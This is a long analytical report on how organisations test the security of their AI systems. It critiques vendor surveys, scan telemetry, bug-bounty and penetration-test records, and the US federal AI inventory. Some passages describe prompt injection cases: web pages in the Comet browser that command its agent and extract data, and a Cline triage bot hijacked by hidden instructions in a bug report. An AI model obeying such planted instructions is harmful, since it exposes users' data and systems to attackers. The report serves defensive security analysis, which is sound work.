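Most people prefer to report that they do their job well. DSIT tells respondents that their answers are anonymous, to reduce the temptation to make their organisation look good. It says it has no direct evidence that this temptation distorts its results, but a survey rarely contains anything to check the answers against.

Florêncio and Herley give an example of survey answers that can be checked against each other. In several countries, men report between three and nine times as many female sexual partners as women report male ones. With equal numbers of men and women, the averages should be the same, so some people are giving false answers. Most of the discrepancy comes from a small group of men who claim very large numbers. Surveys of AI testing could include a similar check by asking two people at each firm, such as the security leader and an engineer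 who builds the AI systems, and comparing their answers.

Exaggerated answers distort estimates of financial losses far more than they distort percentages. Florêncio and Herley calculate that in a survey of 1,000 people, one person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for the whole US population. One false yes among 300 respondents moves a percentage by only a third of a point. Their paper concludes that "no faith whatever" can be placed in surveys of cybercrime, as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). That is about right for a total built from a few enormous losses, but too harsh for a question about whether a firm has tested its AI.

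HackerOne's cost figures fall somewhere between the two. Stephens's median cost per attack is fairly safe, because one absurd answer barely moves a median. HackerOne doesn't specify in its press release whether the 70% difference in remediation costs compares medians or averages. If it compares averages, a single respondent who reported $50 million would raise the average for the 103 low-coverage firms by almost $500,000. DSIT stopped publishing average breach costs this year for this reason, and its researchers checked suspicious figures against the interview recordings, which an online panel doesn't have.

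### Words and cut-offs

A respondent who doesn't know what a question means will usually answer it anyway. Before the latest Breaches Survey, Ipsos tested its new questions in eight long interviews and then ran a pilot of 22. The word "pseudonymisation" confused respondents and some interviewers couldn't pronounce it, so Ipsos removed it. Ipsos also added answer options to the question about AI security practices.

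"Formally test" can be read in different ways. Respondents who count scans or monitoring will report more testing than those who read the phrase strictly. The looser reading is also more flattering, so vague wording probably raises reported coverage more often than it lowers it. Pentera's conflicting results on prompt injection and penetration testing show how much the answers to two reasonable questions can differ.

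Showing people a list of possible answers also affects what they report. DSIT notes that online respondents who see a list tend to give a wider range of answers than telephone respondents who have to think of their own. It doesn't assume that either group is wrong. A CISO who sees a list may remember a test that happened or report one that didn't.

When a survey groups firms by the share of their AI systems they test, the size of the reported gap depends on the cut-off the sponsor chooses. Suppose that 20% of firms test up to 30% of their AI systems, 14% test 31% to 60%, 36% test 61% to 90%, and 30% test more than that. These figures are invented, but the top two bands add up to HackerOne's 66%. A sponsor who wanted testing to look common could report that 80% of firms test more than 30% of their systems, and one who wanted it to look rare could report that only 30% test more than 90%. HackerOne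 subtracted its 66% from the 94% of firms that added AI systems, which gives a gap of 28 points. The other two cut-offs would give gaps of 14 and 64 points.

Average coverage across HackerOne's two groups can only be guessed from the bands. If each firm sits in the middle of its band, the average is about 63% (0.66 × 80.5% + 0.34 × 30%). DSIT avoids using midpoints for the costs of breaches because its respondents' figures tend to cluster towards the bottom of each band. Coverage may not cluster in the same way, since a firm with one or two systems can easily test none or all of them.

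### What the sponsor chooses

Respondents mostly have reasons to make their testing look better. A survey sponsor that sells testing has reasons to make respondents' testing look worse, and it chooses the questions, the cut-off and the headline results. These biases don't reliably cancel out, because respondents influence the number itself, while the sponsor influences which number readers see and how they interpret it.

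A vendor can mislead readers by choosing which survey results to publish, even when every published number is correct. If it compares two groups of firms on 20 independent measures and the groups don't really differ on any of them, there is still a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one comparison looks statistically significant at the 5% level. Small subgroups make this worse, as Kiteworks' single red-teaming respondent in education showed.

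News sites then shorten the headline further. SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) opens by stating that most organisations still don't assess AI deployments systematically, though two-thirds of the respondents had said they formally test at least 61% of their AI systems.

### What vendor surveys do well

Random samples of businesses can also mislead, because they consist mostly of small firms. Only about 1% of UK businesses with employees have 250 or more staff, so an unadjusted random sample of 300 would contain about three. DSIT interviews more large firms than a random sample would include, but accepts that its survey may still give limited insight into the more sophisticated security problems these firms face. Until 2025 it ran a separate survey of larger organisations, partly to fill this gap.

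Large firms probably also run most of the complicated AI systems. A vendor can find 300 security leaders at such firms and ask them about agents, prompt injection and red teaming, terms that most small shop owners would not know. It can also ask about a new kind of system within months of its appearance.

The British government used a similar method from 2012 to 2015, when its security surveys relied on a self-selecting online sample that favoured large businesses. It replaced them with the Breaches Survey, which uses a random sample, and DSIT warns that results from the two series can't be compared.

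Vendor surveys are most useful when the sponsor publishes enough for others to check its claims. Pentera prints its questions beside the answers, so readers can see that its 96% figure includes tests of phishing emails. Comparisons within a survey can also be more reliable than the overall level of testing it reports. If respondents exaggerate testing by about the same amount for every kind of system, the finding that firms test AI less often than cloud servers would still hold.

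Some online samples are better than others. The best of the seven platforms in Zhang and colleagues' study had a failure rate of 6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from that of people tested in person. A vendor that names its panel and describes its checks gives readers more reason to trust its figures than one that reports only the number of respondents.

### Checking a new figure

- **What is it a percentage of?** It could be firms, AI systems, respondents, or only those respondents who use AI.
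- **How did the firm count its AI?** Coverage of known systems is usually an upper limit on true coverage.
- **Who answered, and how did the pollster find them?** Some companies now ask AI what people would think instead of asking people, as Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains.
- **What counted as a test?** If the sponsor hasn't published the question, a scan or questionnaire may be enough.
- **How many people are behind the number?** In a group of 17, one person is 6%.
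- **Would another cut-off change the story?** The full distribution of answers is worth more than the share above one line.
- **Is there an earlier figure from similar respondents?** A claim that a gap is widening needs one, and a change in who answered can look like a trend, as it may have in the World Economic Forum's series.
- **What does the sponsor sell?** The answer is a reason to read the questions before the headline.

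## What records of deployed systems and tests show

Some security companies can count flaws and tests directly, because their software scans customers' systems and their testers log every weakness they find. Governments and researchers also publish lists of AI systems with details about each one. These sources avoid some of the guesswork in surveys, which rely on security leaders' estimates. However, calculating the share of systems that have been tested requires both the number tested and the total, and few of these sources include either number.

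### Vulnerable packages

Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses telemetry, which is data that software collects automatically, from the production systems of more than 1,200 Orca customers in the second quarter of 2026. About half of these customers had adopted AI to build their own applications. Orca sells a tool that scans companies' cloud accounts, so the data exclude firms that don't use Orca and probably most AI that runs outside a customer's cloud accounts, such as a chatbot that staff open in a browser.

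Of the organisations with AI packages, 81% had at least one known vulnerability in those packages. A package is ready-made code that developers add to their own programs, and many on Orca's list have uses well beyond AI. Pillow, for example, opens and resizes images. A single flaw in Pillow affected 72.8% of AI adopters. If the two percentages describe the same group of firms, nine in ten of the vulnerable firms had that flaw. An online shop that uses Pillow to make product thumbnails could have the same flaw without running any AI.

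Ordinary software has similar problems. *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps* (Williams, 2026) describes an earlier Orca study of all kinds of software at 1,079 organisations, more than 81% of which deployed vulnerable third-party code. Tenable (2026) found a critical flaw in at least one third-party package at 86% of organisations, compared with 74% for AI packages in Orca's data. The samples differ, but the figures do not suggest that firms maintain AI packages less well than the rest of their software.

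A vulnerable package also doesn't prove that nobody tested the system. The Pillow flaw has a catalogue number from 2026, so a tester who checked the system against a database of known flaws in December 2025 would not have found it. In other cases, a tester may have reported an old flaw that the firm left unfixed because attackers couldn't reach the affected code. Leaving flaws unfixed for that reason has become riskier, since 50.1% of Orca's AI alerts now concern flaws with a publicly available method of attack, up from 0.2% in its 2024 report. The alerts come from an automated scan, so every system in the data has had the kind of check that a lenient security leader might report as a test.

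### The 99.9%

Orca also found that 99.9% of AI vulnerability alerts with an available fix remained unpatched (104,284 of 104,390), and concludes that firms install roughly one in a thousand of the fixes they could. But it describes the alerts it counted as "unique alerts that could be closed today", which sounds like a list of outstanding work. If an alert drops off the list once a firm installs the fix, nearly everything on the list will be unpatched however quickly firms work, and the 99.9% figure does not show what share of available fixes they install.

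Other figures in the same report suggest that firms do install fixes. Among AI adopters, 82.5% use the machine-learning package scikit-learn, but only 32.9% have a copy with a particular flaw from 2024. So about 60% of the firms that use it appear to have no copy with that flaw. Some of them must have started with a later version, but more than a few others very likely updated.

The share of alerts left open, even if reliable, can differ widely from the share of firms that leave alerts open. If one firm runs an outdated package in 1,000 places, gets an alert for each and fixes none, while nine other firms get one alert each and fix it, 99% of the alerts are open although 90% of the firms have fixed everything. The 81% figure has the opposite weakness, because a firm with one minor flaw counts the same as a firm with a thousand serious ones.

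Unlike most of the surveys, Orca has published comparable figures for two years, 2024 and 2026. Of the ten security measures in Orca's table, six worsened and four improved. This is more mixed than the claim by Woo (2026), in *2026 State of AI Security*, an article for Orca, that the gap between adoption and security widened "on nearly every metric". The share of Anthropic customers with a key (a password for software) stored in an unsafe place rose from 13% to 40%, while the equivalent share for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, fell from 35% to 25%. Part of either change could be due to Orca having different customers in the two years.

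Telemetry needs the same checking as survey answers. Orca reports that 80% of organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, have left all five of its main insecure default settings in place. That cannot be right, because only 47.9% had left one particular setting of the five in place. The 80% must describe something else, perhaps individual deployments or firms with at least one of the settings.

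Orca can count some AI systems but has no record of which ones anyone has attacked. It found 786 agents on Bedrock, an Amazon service through which firms use models from several suppliers, and found that 57% of organisations using Bedrock had not configured its guardrails. The 57% figure concerns defences rather than testing, and it may include firms that use Bedrock only to summarise documents and run no agents there.

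### Bug reports

HackerOne (2025) reports that 1,121 of its customers' bug bounty programmes allowed outside researchers to attack AI in 2025, an increase of 270% in a year. The company also recorded a 210% rise in reports of AI vulnerabilities.

As with the incidents in HackerOne's survey, more reports don't necessarily mean less secure AI, because testing uncovers flaws that were already there. The number of reports depends on three things:

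reports = programmes with AI in scope × effort per programme × flaws found per unit of effort

Since programmes grew faster than reports, the number of AI reports per programme fell:

change in reports per programme = 3.10 / 3.70 − 1 ≈ −16%

This doesn't prove that AI became safer either. Many of the new programmes probably opened partway through the year, which gave researchers less time to find anything. Prompt injection is an exception to the fall. Reports of it rose by 540%, or about 73% per programme, so extra programmes alone can't explain the increase. Researchers may have become better at finding it, or more systems may have become vulnerable to it. Researchers' methods were also changing, as 70% of those HackerOne surveyed used AI tools in their work.

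The growth in programmes counts somewhat against the view that testing is falling further behind. In roughly the same period, the share of US firms using AI rose by 68% under the Census Bureau's first wording, so AI entered HackerOne's programmes much faster than it spread among firms. The comparison is loose because HackerOne's programmes grew from a base of only about 300, and the number of AI systems at each customer may have grown faster than the number of firms using AI.

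HackerOne's records can't show what share of organisations' AI systems have been tested. A firm might include one chatbot in its programme and exclude its other nineteen AI systems. Inclusion only gives researchers permission to attack a system, and they might all choose targets that pay more.

### Test results and repairs

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests that the testing company Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests.

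The increase is in the share of findings that are serious, which is different from the number of serious flaws in each system. A chatbot could have a higher share than an ordinary website but fewer serious flaws. For example, if a test of the website produced 20 findings and 12% were serious, that would be 2.4 serious flaws, while 32% of five findings from a test of the chatbot would be 1.6. Testers may also disagree about how to rate a successful prompt injection, because the harm depends on what the model can access.

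Organisations had fixed 38% of the high-risk findings in AI applications, the lowest rate for any type of test. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives 77% for APIs. Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low rate largely to weaknesses inside the models, which customers often can't fix. He recommends that they limit the damage by blocking the model's access to data.

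Part of the difference may come from the age of the findings. A flaw reported last week counts as unfixed, even if an engineer is already working on it. Firms have only recently begun to test AI applications in large numbers, so more of the AI findings are probably new. A fairer comparison would follow AI and API findings for the same length of time after each report, such as six months.

The repair rate for AI has also improved, from 21% a year earlier. Over the same year, the median time to fix a high-risk AI flaw rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt explains that firms had previously fixed only the easy flaws and are now tackling harder ones. The numbers fit that explanation. The median covers only the flaws that firms eventually fixed, so it marks the point by which they had fixed half of those:

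earlier data: half of 21% ≈ 10.5% of all serious findings fixed within 19 days

later data: half of 38% ≈ 19% of all serious findings fixed within 36 days

That is a little over half a percentage point a day in both years. Firms may have worked at about the same speed but for longer.

Cobalt's records include only applications that have been tested, so they can't be used to estimate how many have not. They do illustrate a weakness of using coverage, the share of systems tested, to measure security. A firm that tests all ten of its AI systems has 100% coverage even if it fixes only 38% of the serious flaws.

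### The federal inventory

The US government's inventory is closer to a full list of AI systems. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses and gives details of each. Published growth rates differ because the 2024 total was revised. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculates a 105% increase from an early total, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which matches the revised total. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings warns that some offices are unsure what to report.

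The form has one question about testing: "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" OMB requires an answer only for fully deployed uses that are high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Only 445 uses are high-impact, and some of those are not yet deployed.

In its April 2025 memorandum on federal AI use, the US Office of Management and Budget asks for tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and identify the benefits of using the AI. An agency that can't see a supplier's code may send the AI queries and observe the outputs. For a tool that assesses benefit claims, staff could run old claims through it and compare its answers with the original decisions. The tool could pass without any security test, such as hiding a malicious instruction in a claim.

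OMB deals with security separately. Agencies need an authorisation to operate for their information systems, which is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk, and they report in the inventory whether each AI use has one. But an authorisation can cover a whole computing platform of which the AI is a small part, so having one doesn't show that anyone tested the AI by attacking it. Agencies also report whether they monitor the "performance and security" of high-impact AI, which is different from testing it.

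AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 45 high-impact uses with completed pre-deployment testing, 82 with testing in progress and 318 with no answer. The 318 are uses, although AI Analytics says that "roughly seven in ten agencies" have said nothing about such safeguards. Some of these uses didn't need an answer because they were not yet deployed. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, so the way it fills in the form could account for many of the missing answers.

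Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. This is a fairer measure of poor reporting, although the missing information could be about an appeal process rather than a test.

Agencies also had until April 2026 to carry out the required safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop reports that several edited their inventories around the deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. Removing the label from untested uses raises the tested share without any testing, and removing it from 100 of them would raise that share from 10% to 13%. A firm's tested share rises in the same way when it retires untested systems.

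OMB could use the inventory to measure testing coverage by asking for the date of each deployed use's last adversarial security test. It already has the list of uses, which is harder for most companies to compile than the test dates.

### What suppliers disclose

Many organisations buy their AI and rely partly on the supplier's testing. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how 264 AI vendors handle reports of vulnerabilities. It found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that did address AI accepted reports of prompt injection 71% of the time, but accepted reports of jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) only 27% of the time.

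A missing reporting channel is a bad sign, since a researcher who finds a flaw may have nowhere to send it, but the supplier might still employ its own testers. A policy can also be useful without mentioning AI. If it invites reports of leaked customer data, it presumably covers a leak through a chatbot. Piao and colleagues excluded companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, so their study describes organisations that sell AI, not the much larger number that use it.

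Published safety test results for AI agents are rarer than channels for reporting vulnerabilities. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, including 13 for automating business tasks. Eighteen had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities, but the researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

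Where the index "found no information" on testing, testing may still have taken place. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, and received substantive comments on only four of the agents. Their case studies include an example of private testing. HubSpot says that an outside company ran a penetration test of its Breeze agents, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Breeze isn't among the three agents for which the index lists documented third-party testing, so outsiders have tested more than three.

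Safety results also cover topics other than security, such as whether a model helps people make weapons. The index is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of a lack of testing. For a customer choosing between two products, though, a secret test is not much more useful than no test.

### Two security failures

The index includes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. In 2025 security researchers found several prompt injection flaws in it. Text on a malicious web page could act as a command to the agent, and specially made links could extract data from services the user had connected. Staufer and colleagues found no third-party testing or published safety evaluation of Comet, although Perplexity had published research on defences against prompt injection. The company may have run private tests that missed these flaws or found them too late.

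The second case caused more direct harm. Cline is a coding assistant with more than five million users, and its developers used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports. According to Orca Security, the researcher Adnan Khan revealed in February 2026 that anyone could hijack the bot by filing a public report with hidden instructions. An unknown attacker used the flaw to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed another AI agent on about 4,000 developers' machines in eight hours. Orca doesn't mention any earlier test of the bot. Even thorough testing of the coding assistant could have missed the flaw, because the bot was a separate AI system that the developers used internally.

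Failures alone are a poor guide to how much testing a company does. Staufer and colleagues list eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, including ChatGPT, which has documented third-party testing, and Claude Code, the only product with public information on all eight safety topics in the index. Popular products attract more researchers, who find more flaws. An obscure HR assistant with no reported flaws may be secure, or nobody may have tried to break it.

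### Checking the surveys against the records

The records support the suspicion that security leaders undercount their AI. Orca found an average of roughly 15 agents at each organisation using Bedrock, one of several such services, while HackerOne's survey treated eight to ten AI systems in total as a larger footprint. A few heavy users could raise Orca's average, and some of the agents may be abandoned experiments. Even so, a CISO who counts products will probably get a much lower number than software that counts agents.

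Some evidence also suggests that senior staff are too optimistic. In the Cyentia Institute report's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of top executives thought their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, compared with 15% of practitioners. The question wasn't about AI coverage, and the two groups may have worked at different organisations. But most surveys of AI testing rely heavily on senior respondents, and the 42-point gap is a reason to survey their staff as well.

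No record confirms or refutes HackerOne's finding that two-thirds of firms test at least 61% of their AI systems. Orca can see many of the systems but not whether they have been tested, and Cobalt sees only the systems that customers send it to test. A firm that uses both companies could work out what share of its own AI systems has been tested by matching each one in its cloud accounts to a test report.

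## Why testing lags behind deployment

Security leaders blame a lack of expertise more often than a lack of money. Pentera asked its 300 respondents for the two biggest barriers to securing their AI. Half chose a lack of internal expertise, 48% poor visibility of where their organisation uses AI, 36% a lack of dedicated tools, 30% unclear testing methods and 17% a limited budget. The question was about AI security in general, so respondents who chose expertise may have been thinking of monitoring or access rules instead of testing. Pentera sells automated testing, so it benefits if customers believe they have the money but lack the skills and tools.

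Respondents could also choose only two answers, and nearly all of them chose two, since the shares add up to 199%. A barrier that every firm ranked third would have scored zero, so the 17% is not the share of firms whose budget limits their testing. Budget also overlaps with the other answers, because a firm that lacks expertise can pay a testing company, and an executive who chose "expertise" may work for a firm that has decided not to pay for one.

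### Skills, tools and methods

A conventional penetration tester knows how to find a forgotten trial account but may not know how to word an instruction hidden in a CV, how often to repeat it, or what result counts as a successful attack. A firm without this expertise will probably run the checks its staff do know and then deploy the system.

Several surveys report such a shortage. O'Reilly (2024), a technology publisher that also sells training, found that 33.9% of more than 1,300 technology professionals reported a shortage of AI security skills. In a larger survey by ISC2, which certifies security professionals, 41% of 16,029 practitioners named AI as a pressing skills need (cited by Pentera). The Cloud Security Alliance also found persistent skills gaps.

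Job advertisements depend less on opinion. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that research led by Cisco found these ads had doubled across the G7 countries. But many of those employers may want people who can use AI rather than attack it. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the 209 security professionals O'Reilly surveyed in September 2026 used chatbots or copilots for research and documentation.

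The shortage predates today's chatbots. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). All 28 said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted attack. In the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), 13 practitioners mentioned defences. All 13 named ordinary ones, such as passwords or encryption, but only eight named any specific to machine learning.

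For *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to look for causes other than lack of knowledge. They found that practitioners struggled to judge how much risk they faced, and that their employers gave them little training and rewarded other goals. Older studies like this one mainly concern attacks such as altering an image to fool a classifier, so they provide only indirect evidence about prompt injection. But they suggest that hiring a few specialists won't be enough if managers have no reason to ask for their work.

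A constant skills shortage can explain why testing coverage is low, but coverage would fall only if the number of AI systems grew faster than the number of people who can test them.

There is also evidence that ordinary security skills are very useful for testing AI systems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research ran on commercial agent products in 2025. Prompt injection played a part, but many of the weaknesses were types that security staff have known about for years, such as poor isolation between the software and the machines hosting it. A competent conventional tester could have found some of these, so a firm without AI specialists still has good reason to test.

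When Eykholt and colleagues asked about existing protections, they learned that developers had assumed the cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had already hosted other applications. That assumption is probably common. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features built into AI and cloud services came second, controls they had built themselves came third, and products made specifically for AI security came last. In Pentera's sample, only 11% had such products, though 64% were evaluating them.

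Existing tools can delay testing by making a system look covered. A scanner will report that the server behind an AI assistant is fully patched, and a manager may see a green light on a dashboard even though nobody has sent the assistant a hostile document. Zeltser found that dedicated controls were least common for three parts of an agent: the software that connects the model to its tools, the text passing through it, and the credentials it uses. Respondents worried most about the text and the credentials, so many of them apparently know that these defences are weak.

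Unclear methods are a more specific obstacle, cited by 30% of respondents in Pentera's December 2025 survey. Majumdar and colleagues note that practitioners don't agree on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming. Managers will find it hard to write a contract for a test if they can't say what counts as passing. This obstacle should shrink as standards bodies publish guidance. OWASP's testing guide appeared in 2025, so few firms can have adopted it by the time of the survey. If the share citing unclear methods falls over the next few years but testing doesn't rise, unclear methods were not the main obstacle.

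Poor visibility explains less of the lag than the 48% figure suggests. Organisations can't test systems they don't know about, so shadow AI makes true coverage lower than reported coverage. But the third of firms in HackerOne's survey that test 60% or less of their AI were presumably reporting only on systems they knew about, so something else must have kept the rest of those systems untested.

### Who is supposed to test it?

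In Pentera's survey, 56% of respondents said that several teams share responsibility for securing AI. Another 20% said the security team is responsible, and 16% said IT is.

Suppose the personnel department buys a CV-scoring tool. IT connects it to the file store, lawyers check the contract, and the security team sends the supplier a questionnaire. All four have done their jobs, but nobody has tested the tool by attacking it. A proper test needs someone who can pay for it, get the supplier's permission and delay the launch if the result is bad, and in many companies those powers belong to three different people.

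Eykholt and colleagues found a similar problem in one of the products they tested, a platform that let customers build and publish their own agents. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before production. Customers could just as easily have assumed that the platform already had them.

Surveys disagree about how often nobody is responsible for AI security. Only 1% of Pentera's respondents said nobody owned it. In Zeltser's survey, one in eight said their organisation had not yet established who was accountable, and another one in eight said accountability was shared with no primary owner. The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable at fewer than half of the organisations. "Shared responsibility" is a more comfortable answer than "no defined ownership", so the 56% of Pentera's respondents who chose it probably include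 both firms with a clear lead and firms where everyone waits for someone else to act.

ITPro's *Organizations face ticking timebomb over AI governance* reports on a survey by the IT company Trustmarque, in which 19% of respondents had no clear owner for AI governance and only 8% had fully built governance into software development. Governance includes bias and explainability as well as security, so these figures alone are weak evidence about testing.

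It is harder to show that unclear ownership causes less testing. Zeltser reports that respondents whose organisations had not settled accountability were about twice as likely to have no dedicated control for any AI asset as those with an accountable CISO. But the first group is small, perhaps 40 people, and the finding is about controls rather than testing. A firm might also lack both an owner and controls simply because it is new to AI. Pentera asked the same respondents about ownership and penetration testing, so it could check whether firms with a single owner test more. If they don't, the ownership explanation is doubtful.

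### Systems that someone else controls

An organisation that buys an AI system has a harder time testing it and can do less with the results. The customer usually can't inspect the model and may need the supplier's permission to attack it. If a test finds that the model obeys hidden instructions, the customer can restrict the model's access to data but can't retrain it. Many buyers therefore leave testing to the supplier. One respondent in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, who used machine learning as an online service, said the firm would "expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms".

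DSIT's 2024 survey gives some support to this explanation. Of the firms using AI, 40% had security practices specifically for it. The figure was 31% among firms that had bought ready-made products and 63% among those that had paid someone to develop AI for them. The difference is large, but the 63% figure comes from only 35 firms, so its margin of error is about 16 points even if the sample was random.

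Firms that developed AI in-house were neither more nor less likely than average to have specific practices, which suggests that control over the model is not the deciding factor. The way firms buy AI may explain the difference. A firm that commissions software has to write a specification, which may include security, whereas a firm that buys a subscription only has to accept the terms. Size could also matter, because very small firms had the same low rate of 31% and were more likely to buy some kinds of AI ready-made.

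Few customers demand much of suppliers either. In the same survey, 39% of businesses said they didn't expect AI companies to build in any particular security features, and 33% weren't sure. Suppliers have little commercial reason to publish test results that customers haven't asked for.

### A fixed number of tests

Even a skilled team with clear responsibility can fall behind. Suppose it can run 12 security tests a year. The firm starts with 20 AI systems, all recently tested, and adds eight a year. Each year, new models, data or tools change half of the tested systems so much that the old results no longer apply.

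The team can run 12 tests in the first year. That is enough to cover either the eight new systems or the ten whose tests have lapsed, but six too few to cover both.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems in production | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Earlier tests that lapse | – | 10 | 11 | 11.5 |
| New tests and retests | – | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Systems with a current test | 20 | 22 | 23 | 23.5 |
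| Coverage | 100% | 79% | 64% | 53% |

The fractions in the final year are averages. The team never slows down, and the number of systems with a current test rises every year, yet coverage falls by almost half. There is also a ceiling:

most systems with a current test = tests per year / share that lapse each year = 12 / 0.5 = 24

At this rate, the team can never keep more than 24 systems up to date. To maintain full coverage, it would need to run 18 tests in the first year, 22 in the second and 26 in the third.

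Planned budget increases are much smaller than that. In Pentera's survey, 64% of firms expected their penetration-testing budget to grow by 1% to 10% in 2026, and only 6% expected a larger increase. A 10% increase would buy this team about one extra test. Even if the team's capacity grew by 10% every year, its coverage would drop to 66% by the third year.

Some of the money for securing AI must come from other security work. Between 78% and 85% of Pentera's respondents expected AI to raise their security budget (the report's chart and text disagree), but only 66% planned to raise overall security spending, excluding salaries. At least 12% of firms therefore expected to spend more on AI security out of a total that wasn't growing. Only 35% expected AI to add security staff. By September 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026)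 described AI as the leading reason for new security investment, although overall budgets had barely grown.

Software also appears to be changing faster. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, covered in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026), 82% of respondents said that AI-driven development had increased the volume of updates to their cloud infrastructure. On average, organisations enforced fewer than three of the eight security checks for new deployments that the survey asked about, and only 37% enforced manual security reviews. These figures cover all kinds of cloud software, but AI applications run on the same infrastructure, and the same security staff often have to review both.

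The result in this example depends heavily on how much work a retest takes. If checking what has changed takes half as much work as a full test, the first year requires the equivalent of 13 tests instead of 18, and the team nearly keeps up. Automation could help even more. In 2025, 11 of 15 red teamers in one interview study had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on those available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, and companies such as HackerOne now sell penetration tests that agents carry out. If coverage stays low even after tests become cheap, then limited capacity was not the main reason testing lagged.

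If the capacity explanation is right, the firms that added the most AI systems should have tested the smallest share of their systems. HackerOne could check this with its survey data, which include the number of systems and the share tested at each firm, but it has not published the comparison.

### Tests that come late

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming generative AI. Eleven said testing began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a delayed launch, so managers have a reason to hope the testers find nothing.

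Some managers made that hope clear. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later. In a test of weather-prediction software, the testers paused the sensors connected to the AI system. Their leaders were furious and ordered them to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

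The testers often had little power to object. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said his company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would pursue the least compliant.

Ren and colleagues recruited partly through participants' contacts, and more than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year. Much of the interviewees' work concerned harmful content rather than security. The interviews can show how a company comes to discourage testing, but they can't be used to estimate how many companies do.

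The Palo Alto Networks survey suggests that the pressure is widespread. Pogorelec reports that 39% of respondents said business pressure to release software quickly got in the way of fixing problems before deployment, and 35% cited worries about slowing development. On average, 19% of serious application flaws had reached production in the previous 90 days. These answers are about fixing known flaws, though, so late testing may explain poor repairs better than it explains low coverage. It affects coverage mainly when a team skips a test because it has no time left to act on the result.

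The problem also predates chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) argued that many barriers to secure AI are social and cultural, because developers earn recognition for small performance gains and organisations treat security as secondary. It recommended public funding for research, since industry may invest too little on its own.

### What insurers ask for

Outside pressure could make up for weak incentives inside the firm. In Pentera's survey, 44% of respondents said their cyber insurer requires proof of penetration testing of their AI, 52% said it doesn't, and 4% weren't sure. A callout on the same page of the report wrongly describes the 44% as a share of "cyber insurance providers" rather than respondents.

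The survey questioned insured firms, not insurers, and the percentage of firms that report a requirement can be very different from the percentage of insurers that impose one. About 132 firms reported a requirement. If three big insurers covered all of them and 27 smaller insurers covered the other firms, only 10% of insurers would require proof.

Even the correct figure is uncertain, because some respondents may never have read the policy. Only 4% said they did not know, which is a little surprising. Insurers' own application forms would be better evidence.

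The effect of insurers' requirements on testing is also unclear. Pentera reports that 52% of firms direct penetration testers at AI and 44% face an insurer's requirement. Almost all of the testing could happen because insurers demand it, or the two could be unrelated. If they were independent, only about 23% of firms would have both, and another 21% would have a requirement without directing their testers at AI. Pentera has the survey responses needed to settle this, but it published only the totals.

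An insurer's requirement for security testing may not much increase the share of AI systems that get tested, even when firms comply. A firm with twenty AI systems can show proof of a test after testing a single chatbot. Insurers would need to ask for a list of systems and their test dates to influence whether the other nineteen are tested.

### What the law requires

No general law in the EU, the UK or the US requires organisations to test the security of every AI system they run. Organisations do have narrower duties, most of which depend on the data or industry involved and apply whether or not the system uses AI.

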